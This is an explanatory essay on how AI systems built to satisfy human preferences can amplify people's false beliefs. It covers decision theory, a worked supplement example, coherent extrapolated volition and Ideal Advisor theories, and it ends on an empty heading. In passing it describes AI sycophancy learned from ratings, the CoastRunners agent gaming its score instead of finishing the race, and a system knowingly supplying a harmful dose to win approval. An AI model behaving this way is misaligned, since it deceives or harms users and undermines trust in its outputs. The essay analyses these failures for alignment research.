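# How AI built to satisfy human preferences can magnify human ignorance, and the proposed remedies

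## How a false belief enters a preference, and what an optimiser does with it

Developers often build AI systems to do what people want, as indicated by a person's instructions, a record of people's choices or a model of which answers people rate highly. A target defined this way is a *preference-based specification*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes reliance on preferences as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

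Preferences depend on beliefs, and beliefs can be false. Someone who asks for antibiotics to treat a cold wants to get well but wrongly believes that antibiotics will help. A pharmacist who hands them over satisfies the preference without treating the cold. An AI system that aims to fulfil the request acts on the same mistake, and it may do so for far more people, take the mistake much further or make it harder to notice. The usual remedies try to replace what people want now with what they would want if they knew more, thought longer or discussed the question with others.

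The mistakes discussed here are *factual errors*, meaning false or badly calibrated beliefs about the world or about what an action will cause. A belief is badly calibrated if a person holds it with more or less confidence than the evidence supports.

### Means, ends and beliefs

An end is something a person wants for its own sake. A means is something they want because they believe it will bring about an end. Health is usually an end, and a course of tablets is a means to it.

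In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume described two ways a desire can depend on a false belief. The desire may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may misjudge cause and effect and choose means that won't achieve their end. In both cases, he thought, the desire ends when the person recognises the mistake. He might want a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases".

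Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* has a sharper case. A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol, and he is about to mix it with tonic and drink it. Relative to his belief he is acting rationally. Yet it would be odd to say that he has a reason to drink the stuff; he only thinks that he has one. His desire fits two descriptions, a desire for gin and a desire for what is in this bottle, and the second exists only because of the mistake. A helper who sets out to deliver "what is in this bottle" poisons him. A helper who sets out to deliver "gin" looks for another bottle. (Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition with a gentler case of the same kind, a person who picks the wrong one of two boxes when looking for a diamond.)

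Decision theory keeps the two parts of a preference separate. In the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, a person chooses among acts, which they value as means. Each act leads to an outcome, which they value for itself, and the outcome depends on the state of the world, which they do not control. Write $p(s)$ for the person's degree of belief that the world is in state $s$. Write $u(a,s)$ for the utility of what happens if they do $a$ in that state, where utility is a number measuring how strongly they prefer the outcome. The person then ranks each act by its expected utility:

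$$V_p(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The ranking of acts combines ends, represented by $u$, with beliefs, represented by $p$. An observer who sees only the ranking cannot separate the two.

Nothing in the formula requires the probabilities to be the person's own. They can equally be the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Let $q$ stand for these better-founded probabilities. Putting $q$ in place of $p$ and leaving $u$ alone gives $V_q(a)$, and the ranking by $V_q$ is the person's *informed preference*: what they would want if the relevant factual errors were gone. If $a_p$ is the act that ranks highest under $p$, and $a_q$ the act that ranks highest under $q$, then the *cost of ignorance* is

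$$C = V_q(a_q) - V_q(a_p)$$

This is the expected utility, judged by the better beliefs, that the person loses by acting on the worse ones. It is never negative, because no act has higher expected utility under $q$ than $a_q$. Someone who acts on a false belief may still be lucky, because this is an average over possible outcomes.

The encyclopedia illustrates the formula with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so taking it is better whenever the chance of rain is above one half. Suppose the evidence warrants a 60 per cent chance of rain, but the person believes it is 40 per cent. They leave the umbrella at home and expect a utility of 6. At 60 per cent, leaving it is worth 4 and taking it is worth 5, so their ignorance lowers their expected utility by 1. Had they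 believed 95 per cent, they would have been further from the evidence but lost nothing, since they would have taken the umbrella anyway. An error reduces expected utility only if it changes what the person does, and the size of the loss depends on what was at stake in that choice.

A preference can depend on beliefs that aren't about cause and effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences contrasts two examples. A person may prefer fluoride toothpaste because they think fluoride prevents cavities, and may lose that preference if they stop believing this. A person may want to win a trip to Florida because they expect good weather there, although winning has no effect on the weather. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports a real case from earlier research by the same team. Inaccurate folk theories shaped students' preferences about their education, and those preferences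 changed when the researchers corrected the theories.

### The kinds of preference an AI could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with. Four concern what a person asks for or wants, and a false belief can enter the first three of these.

- **Instructions.** The system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got exactly that.
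- **Expressed intentions.** The system does what the person means by the instruction. This would have saved Midas. It does not save the man with the petrol, who quite sincerely intends to drink what is in the bottle, and Gabriel notes that intentions can be misinformed.
- **Revealed preferences.** The system does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer. Behaviour comes from $p$ and $u$ together, so it carries the errors in $p$.
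- **Informed preferences.** The system does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. This is the ranking by $V_q$.

The remaining two are the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do. Either could replace preference as the target.

Economists faced this problem with revealed preferences long before AI developers did. Cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and it uses what people will pay as evidence of that. Hausman and McPherson object in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that false beliefs may lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

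Chatbots learn about preferences mostly from ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters, either people or a model standing in for them, compare a system's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater who does not know that a medical answer is wrong may mark it as the better one, and the system is then trained on that mistake. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters who lack expertise fall back on fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) also assumes that rating data often favour agreement and confident wording over correctness, and derives from this a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, called *sycophancy*.

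Much of the literature on remedies is about how to find people's informed preferences, which nobody can observe. Gabriel points out that someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the method no longer relies on observation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a demanding version of informed preferences as those a person would have after thorough, calm and clear-headed deliberation with all the pertinent information. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what these would be.

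A deeper objection is to *purification*, the practice, common in behavioural economics, of removing the errors from people's choices to recover their true preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that this assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, and that the assumption is faulty as both psychology and philosophy. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* disagrees. The formula for $V_q$ helps to show where the dispute lies, because it changes $p$ and holds $u$ fixed. Holding $u$ fixed is clearly safe in the case of the bottle of petrol, because learning what the bottle holds does not alter the man's taste for gin. But when someone is choosing a career or religion, learning more may change what they want for its own sake, and then there is no settled $u$ to hold fixed.

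### Faults that information does not cure

People want things that are bad for them for many reasons besides ignorance. A rough test of whether ignorance is the reason, based on Hume's remark about the fruit, is whether the person would still want the thing if they had the better belief.

In cases of weakness of will, a harmful preference survives better information because the person's belief was never wrong. A smoker may know the exact risk, judge that they should stop, and still light a cigarette. Hume observed that people "often act knowingly against their interest". Better information helps only with ignorance, but Gabriel also names addiction and heavily overweighting near-term rewards as reasons why people choose what harms them.

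Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, wrote that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others would. Part of this adaptation can be a factual error about what is attainable, which information may correct. The rest is a change in what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate such changes from learning because a preference that has adapted to an oppressive setting is no better informed than the one it replaced.

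Two people who disagree morally can hold the same $q$ and rank acts differently because their $u$ differs. Malice is also a matter of $u$. Correcting the beliefs of someone who wants to hurt others makes them better at it, which is why Gabriel thinks there must be limits on what the system may do to satisfy even informed preferences.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the formula. Kazeev and Phan cite psychological studies in which people mix up moral and factual claims and find a claim more probable when it suits their ideology. A disagreement that sounds moral may therefore contain a factual error, and people may keep disagreeing about what sounds like a factual question even after they have all seen the data. Failures of imagination are also hard to classify. *Internal and external reasons* describes a person who wants some development because they have not imagined well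 enough what it would be like, and who stops wanting it when they do. It is hard to say whether that person lacked a fact.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and no real supplement has these numbers. Someone believes that more of a supplement is always better, so that $x$ units are worth $x$ to them. In truth the benefit of each further unit shrinks and then turns into harm, and $x$ units are worth

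$$x - \frac{x^2}{10}$$

The true value rises to a peak of 2.5 at five units, falls to zero at ten and is negative beyond that. The person asks an AI system to get them as many units as it can. A weak optimiser can supply only two, with a true value of 1.6, while a strong one supplies twenty, with a true value of −20.

The cost of ignorance compares each result with what the same system, equally powerful, would have supplied on the correct belief.

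| Most the system can supply | Dose on the false belief | True value | Dose on the correct belief | True value | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

The belief is equally false in every row, but it does no harm up to five units, because the mistaken person and the well-informed person both want more. Past five, the harm is $(x-5)^2/10$, so it grows with the square of the overshoot. Someone who watched the system improve from two units to five would have seen only benefits and had good reason to expect more.

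Greater power does no harm in several cases. The belief may be true, or it may be wrong without changing which act is best, as with the umbrella and the 95 per cent chance of rain. The benefit may level off instead of falling, in which case the extra units are wasted. A person who wrongly thinks the supplement harmful takes none of it and forgoes a benefit of at most 2.5, however much the system could have supplied. Power is also harmless when the system aims at the person's health, has the correct curve and stops at five, or when it raises the dose a little at a time and checks the effect before each step. Greater power is dangerous when a person wrongly believes that more is better, the true benefit falls past some point, and the optimiser is strong enough to pass that point before anyone checks.

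### Four routes of magnification

Suppose a mistake makes each of $N$ people lose $C$ a month until somebody corrects it after $T$ months. The total loss is then $N \times C \times T$. This product is only shorthand, since decision theorists have no agreed way to add one person's utility to another's, but it separates the ways an AI system can make an error worse.

**Wider reach** raises $N$. A pharmacist who is wrong about a supplement misleads the customers of one shop, but a single model may give the same wrong advice to millions. The loss to each person can be too small to notice. At six units the supplement is worth 2.4 instead of 2.5, but a million people together lose 100,000. Kazeev and Phan point to surveys in which people tend to err in the same direction, so their mistakes don't cancel out as random ones might. The median respondent in rich countries underestimates the share of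 the world's children who have had vaccinations and overestimates extreme poverty.

**Stronger optimisation** raises $C$, as in the table. Gabriel writes that a proxy for what people want can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by their true objective. In his example, developers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. One can read this as a false belief by the developers that pursuing a high score would lead to finishing, which became visible only when something searched hard for points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a badly learned target does limited damage in a system with a narrow task and bounded powers.

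**Feedback** changes the belief itself. So far the person was certain that more is better. Suppose instead that they give this a probability of $\pi$ and the true curve a probability of $1-\pi$. Their expected utility is then highest at a dose of $5/(1-\pi)$. At $\pi = 0.5$ they want ten units, which have a true value of zero. If a system that echoes their opinion raises $\pi$ to 0.75, they want twenty units, which have a true value of −20. Kazeev and Phan argue that models do strengthen users' misconceptions by repeating them. They infer this from general psychological research showing that repetition can make a falsehood feel truer. Measuring the effect in conversations with chatbots requires separate experiments. *Constructive Alignment* would prevent this feedback directly by requiring that the expected error in the beliefs behind people's preferences not grow over time.

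**Entrenchment** raises $T$. People ordinarily discover that a dose is bad when they feel ill, and then they stop taking it. They lose that chance to correct the mistake if the act is irreversible, if the system acts faster than anyone can supervise it, or if everybody takes twenty units and no one is left on five for comparison. If a mistake causes a loss of 22.5 a month, the total loss is 22.5 if someone catches it after one month and 270 if it lasts a year. In a 1960 passage that Gabriel quotes, Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Of the four routes, this one has the least evidence. It is supported by an argument that needs little more than the observation that people usually learn by seeing what goes wrong.

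### Whose belief is wrong

A system can supply the twenty units because it has learned from its training data the false belief that more is better. It then predicts a benefit of 20, and the customer ends up at −20. A system can also correctly predict −20 and supply the twenty units anyway, because it is optimising for fulfilling the request or gaining the customer's approval and gives no weight to the customer's health.

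The two conditions need different repairs and different tests. Better data about supplements fixes the first but not the second, where the fault is in the target. Kazeev and Phan want developers to measure a system's accuracy against outside standards, such as its forecasting record, and its honesty by whether it avoids statements that are false or misleading according to its own probabilities. A system that has absorbed the error and recommends twenty units passes the honesty test but fails the accuracy test. A system that estimates −20 and recommends them anyway fails the honesty test. Absorbed errors should become rarer as systems learn more about the world, but more knowledge alone does not fix a target that rewards going along with the customer.

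A developer could instead give the system the person's goals and let it use its own beliefs about the facts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a human and an AI with identical tastes may still decide differently because they believe different things. If the person asked for twenty units, such a system would supply five. If the system's belief is correct, it spares the person a loss of 22.5. If the person was right that more is better, they get 5 when they could have had 20, a loss of 15. Telling the person about the curve before acting avoids both losses, provided that whoever is wrong can recognise the better evidence. If the two still disagree, somebody has to decide whose probabilities the system should use.

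## Coherent extrapolated volition: what people would want if they knew more

One answer is that the system should use its own knowledge only to work out what the person would want if they had that knowledge too. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this idea to what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what a person wants in the sense that matters to someone trying to help them, which can differ from what they ask for. *Extrapolation* means working out what they would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. The volition is *coherent* where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and the AI is supposed to act only on those shared wishes.

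Nobody has built such a system. The arguments for and against it rest on thought experiments and on a much older philosophical debate about what is good for a person.

### Fred and the two boxes

One of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. The person he asks knows that it is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that a helper who simply hands over box A has not helped, and he gives four ways of stating the problem:

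1. Fred is disappointed when he opens box A, and box B would have made him happier.
2. Anyone who knows the facts can predict that he will regret taking box A and would be satisfied with box B.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose A only because he guessed that it was the one.
4. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All four are true of Fred, but they would give an AI different targets. Suppose that box A holds a piece of glass so well cut that Fred never learns it isn't a diamond. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he still has no diamond, and he would have chosen box B had he known. An AI that aims to spare him disappointment can therefore succeed by supplying good glass. To satisfy his informed preference, which is what he would have chosen with the right information, an AI has to find the diamond.

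Even if we know that Fred would want box B, we still have to choose how to help him. Yudkowsky lists several options: advise Fred, open both boxes in front of him, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he takes more care next time. Opening the boxes corrects his belief, while moving the diamond gets him what he wants but leaves him thinking that he guesses well.

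Yudkowsky then asks Fred the much harder question of what a benevolent AI's code should look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills, rather than one missing fact, and to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. This would take years, and he might write quite different programs depending on how those years went. The Fred of today might not recognise any of the people he could become. But some of his present wishes still apply. For example, he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has no idea what a paperclip is.

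### What each clause corrects

Yudkowsky sums up humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, in a sentence he calls poetic, as our wish under a list of conditions. He explains the conditions one at a time.

"Knew more" deals with factual error. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B. In the notation of the expected-utility account, the AI replaces $p$ with $q$ and leaves $u$ unchanged. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives a similar example, in which someone wants to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water. A comment on the essay describes how an AI might handle this. The AI observes the person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that they will drink the bleach. The AI then separates what the person wants for its own sake from what they believe, replaces their beliefs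 with its own and runs the model again, which now predicts that they would choose water.

"Thought faster" covers failures to think through what one already knows. For example, a person who might already know everything about ropes plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, they would see, and prefer, a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The expected utility formula leaves out this kind of mistake because it assumes that people find the best act given their beliefs. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more intelligently under this heading.

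The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" lets the extrapolation change a person's goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred would still wish to be free of hatred after learning that such beings are a myth. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, he is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

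The AI makes two corrections in that case. It corrects Fred's factual error about his own motive, but learning his motive might leave him hating Steve as much as before. The AI arrives at the horrified Fred only by also turning down the hatred, and it justifies this by Fred's own wish to be rid of it.

By "had grown up farther together," Yudkowsky means that the AI should predict who people would become in one another's company, rather than who each would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. Other people are a source of new facts, but he also wants the extrapolation to include the social influences that make people kinder. He would let it leave out influences that aren't worth having, such as a search for the most appealing trash television, so the clause involves choosing which influences shape people's ends.

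The other clauses tell the AI which results to act on, rather than improving anyone's knowledge or character. When humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. The AI also applies the method to the method itself. Before working out what Fred wants, it determines which of his desires he would want it to count. This may lead it to rewrite or replace the method.

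### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolating what someone would want after years of learning can go wrong in ways that correcting their belief about a box cannot. Yudkowsky offers three measures of these problems, which he calls ad hoc.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. An AI might be able to predict only that someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A person who gets a banana doesn't want it, and the same person without one complains indignantly. Fred's wishes are also muddled if he refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is then indignant to find box A empty.
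- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Fred's choice of box B is a short way off, and his rejection of the murder is at a medium distance.

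All three should make the AI more cautious, but they count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

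He argues that the AI should need much wider agreement, and a much more predictable extrapolation, to steer humanity into a particular future than to block one, because a steering mistake eliminates far more possibilities. If humanity had a thousand possible futures, for example, wrongly blocking one would leave 999 open, while wrongly steering everyone into one would close off the other 999.

This works only if a veto closes off little. A distant self who forbade vaccination during an epidemic would close off a great deal, and the AI could have predicted that self just as badly as the one who loves cheesecake. Later in the same document, Yudkowsky stops treating the rules as necessary parts of the starting procedure and treats them as features of a pleasant world to live in, because requiring wide agreement might make the programmers' first design too hard to improve. He also wanted the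 AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess when spread and muddle grow too large.

Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for dealings between people. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. He thought people are too bad at such predictions, and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

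He exempts a superintelligent AI from this limit. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. The stakes are higher than between friends, since few friends can grant a wish that kills. But his two reasons for restraint still apply to an AI, which can also predict people badly and might acquire a habit of interfering from its training.

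As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. But he thinks that if Americans of 1800 had been shown the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with present-day beliefs could likewise reject a better future because of errors that the extrapolation had removed. Without a judge, however, there might be nobody to catch an extrapolation that had gone wrong. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the design would need one.

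### The older idea: a person's good as an informed want

Philosophers had long defined a person's good in a similar way. Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining someone's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every act open to them. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the later debate, starts from Richard Brandt's 1979 book, which defines utility as the satisfaction of the desires a person would have if fully informed. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind such *full-information theories*: a person's good must have some link to what motivates them, and their motivations improve when they know the facts.

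Muehlhauser and Williamson use a simple example to show where the simplest version fails. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no wish to look. Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what the informed self would advise. He imagines an actual person, A, and a version of A, called A+, who has complete factual information, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means. On Railton's view, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation. Rosati (1995) named views of this kind "Ideal Advisor" theories.

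In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and also dehydrated, which people often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness, but he would find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows all this and might well want Lonnie to want the fluids anyway.

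Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them, and that those facts also explain the recommendation. He compares this with radioactive decay. If the objective probability of some rate of decay is one fifth, a perfectly informed observer will put it at one fifth, but their opinion does not set the probability. This suggests that anyone who wants to help Lonnie can study dehydration directly, without simulating Lonnie-Plus. A commenter on Gwern's summary also proposes this short cut in general terms.

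Muehlhauser and Helm recommended this family of theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. Muehlhauser and Williamson then asked whether coherent extrapolated volition inherits the theories' problems, since an AI may have to extrapolate each person before it can extrapolate humanity, and this "Personal CEV" closely resembles an Ideal Advisor. They see an important difference in purpose. The philosophers were defining what is good for a person, so their theories have to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a method for finding that out, so it can be useful without being perfect.

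Lonnie is also an easy case, because he wants to feel better throughout and is wrong only about the means. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) gives a harder one. David is also miserable abroad, and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. His informed self would want him to go if music is good for David for its own sake, but it is unclear how anyone else could tell whether it is. If nobody can, Zhuang argues, the theory may be circular, since what is good for David comes down to what David thinks is good for him. If music is good for David because he loves it now, his good depends on his state of mind and is not the independent fact that Railton wanted. If it is good for him because he would love it with more information, the actual David may feel nothing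 for music and have no reason to go.

### Whether one judge can compare every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To know which of several lives is best for someone, the informed self apparently has to know what living each one is like. Rosati describes this as a bird's-eye perspective on all the lives open to a person. But having some experiences rules out having others. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his earlier example that nobody could sample all their possible first kisses, because after a few they would no longer be a person who has never kissed anyone.

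The informed self might live one life, forget it, live the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel argues, in Muehlhauser and Williamson's summary, that someone who suddenly remembers many lives may be too changed to judge what any one of them was worth to the person living it, and that the process might drive them mad. Even without amnesia there would be no single informed self, because people's outlooks change over time. The informed version of someone at twenty may disagree with the informed version at sixty.

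Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another. None would have to forget anything, and the parliament would have a procedure for settling disagreements. They admit that no member would have lived every life, that a badly chosen parliament could produce "a vote by the mad", and that detailed simulations of people might have moral claims. A commenter on the essay asks why a parliament should settle comparisons within one person when it is not an accepted final answer to comparisons between people.

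Lowering the standard for the ideal judge seems a better reply. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument requires the judge never to err, and that an agent following any moral system could fail that test. He cites two thesis writers who argue along similar lines. Stephen Campbell accepts a ranking of lives that is accurate but not perfectly precise, since people manage with such rankings in everyday choices, such as between ice creams. Anton Tupa thinks the judge can assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. We can know that a person who wants water would reject bleach without ranking every experience they could have. The lower standard is less reassuring when an AI must make an irreversible choice between whole ways of life.

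### Whether information can distort a desire

Other critics, among them Allan Gibbard and David Velleman, objected that vivid information can change a desire without correcting it. Someone who has agreed to an operation, knowing the risks, might watch a detailed film of the surgeon at work and refuse to go ahead because it frightened them, even though they learned nothing new about their chances. A table of survival rates might have the opposite effect, although nothing in it contradicts the film. Anyone who gives the informed self all the facts therefore has to decide how to present them.

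Railton partly concedes the point in a footnote. Giving a person enough information to discover their real interests may disturb their psychology and change the very thing we hoped to observe. He treats this as a measurement problem that also affects ordinary surveys, since just reflecting on a preference can change it. He recommends caution and a theory of the disturbance. It also helps that his account treats the informed self as an adviser. Lonnie-Plus may have lost all appetite after studying digestion, but his advice depends on what he would want in Lonnie's place. Railton admits, though, that the informed self (A+) may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside.

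A commenter on the essay who calls himself Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, gives a stronger example. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea. An accurate forecast must include that craving, but he doesn't want the AI to treat it as a reason to give him heroin. He wants the AI to predict the addict's experience and then judge it by his current values. He grants that this shifts the difficulty to building a judge that cares about his future selves without adopting their desires.

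The idealization could also require less information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, who came up with the glass of petrol example, required only that a person be free of false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they have accurate powers of imagination. Fred, for example, needs to know just one fact about one box. An AI that adds fewer facts has fewer chances to distort what he wants, though someone must still decide which of his beliefs count as errors.

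### Whether the informed self is a stranger

According to Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind all theories that base a person's good on their desires is that this good should not be wholly foreign to them. But a being with complete knowledge may have very little in common with Lonnie. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

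In Sobel's most extreme version of the worry, the ideal self might conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to a person judging what their life would be like after severe brain damage. The judgment would reflect how much they had lost more than how good the remaining life was. They concede that their parliament does not clearly help here. One commenter on their essay replies that an ideal self who found ordinary life so poor should advise improving the person, since whatever produced the ideal self could presumably do the same for the original. Another, who calls himself Eliezer, cites the finding in behavioural economics that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Because people judge gains and losses from a shifting starting point, their preferences are inconsistent. He argues that an AI would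 have to remove this way of judging to get any consistent extrapolation, and that the ideal self would then no longer see the ordinary self's life as a terrible loss compared with its own.

In milder cases the strangeness is less of a problem than it sounds. Sobel, who first attacked informed desires and later defended them, observes that a person who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may have no desire for it and still love it on the first spoonful. Visitors ask local people where to eat without feeling alienated by the answer. The ice cream or the meal is linked to the actual person because it would please them as they are. Railton's account preserves that link for the fluids, because they suit Lonnie's body and his wish to feel well.

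Yudkowsky's measure of distance treats strangeness as a matter of degree, which seems right. But it is flawed because it counts an answer as distant if it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now, whether the answer is alien or the person is stubborn. Someone who will never listen to evidence about box B is far from the truth by this measure, but their stubbornness gives their objection no extra weight.

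### Why correct desires at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles philosophers to make these corrections. As Sobel presents the argument, Enoch compares desires to the readings of a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which a failing watch may miss. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if desires make things good, there is no obvious reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. If informed desires are better because they are more reliable guides to what is good, then something other than desire must make it good. Enoch agrees that informed desires yield more plausible verdicts, but he thinks that choosing them for that reason alone is ad hoc.

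Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. He describes a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers have people clean their palates, make sure they are equally hungry for each flavour and vary the order. These steps give the tasters an accurate impression of each flavour without anyone having to know in advance which is best. The facts about the ice cream exist beforehand, but the taster's liking settles which flavour is their favourite. Enoch remained unconvinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

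An AI developer can avoid much of this by using extrapolation only to find out what is good for people. The developer then has reason to improve the extrapolation because that makes its results more accurate, just as people charge a watch so that it tells the right time. But Yudkowsky's later account, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, comes with a theory that asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. On that theory, the extrapolation helps determine what is right, so Enoch's question applies again.

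### What the later account changes

The 2004 text describes coherent extrapolated volition as the procedure that a superintelligent AI should start from. Arbital advises against using it in a first attempt, because an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one that carries out limited tasks, and because even phrases like "know more" are complicated and full of value judgments. It says developers should build the limited system first and might then agree on coherent extrapolated volition as the target for their second.

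Arbital also reorganises the poetic clauses into three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more *reflectivity*, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. The three directions don't include growing up together.

The later account, on Arbital, also covers what should happen when people's extrapolated wishes disagree. If the wishes agree that an AI should not turn people into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. If the wishes agree about nothing, the developers have probably defined extrapolation badly. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions until one seems to work, because that one may just be the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

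Individual preferences can fail to cohere too. Someone choosing a pizza may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices, but other people can still help them. They could offer a pizza with all three toppings, or work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. They could also let the person choose and make sure that none of the pizza is poisonous.

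A note from 2023 on Arbital accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of Bostrom's original parliament. That parliament's bargaining starts from a lottery in which each member has a chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that the hell would be a hundred times as bad as a good future would be good. Call the good future +1 and the hell −100. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth

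$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give up the entire future in exchange for a promise of no hell. The problem is malice, which telling the malicious members more facts would not fix.

### What reflection adds to information

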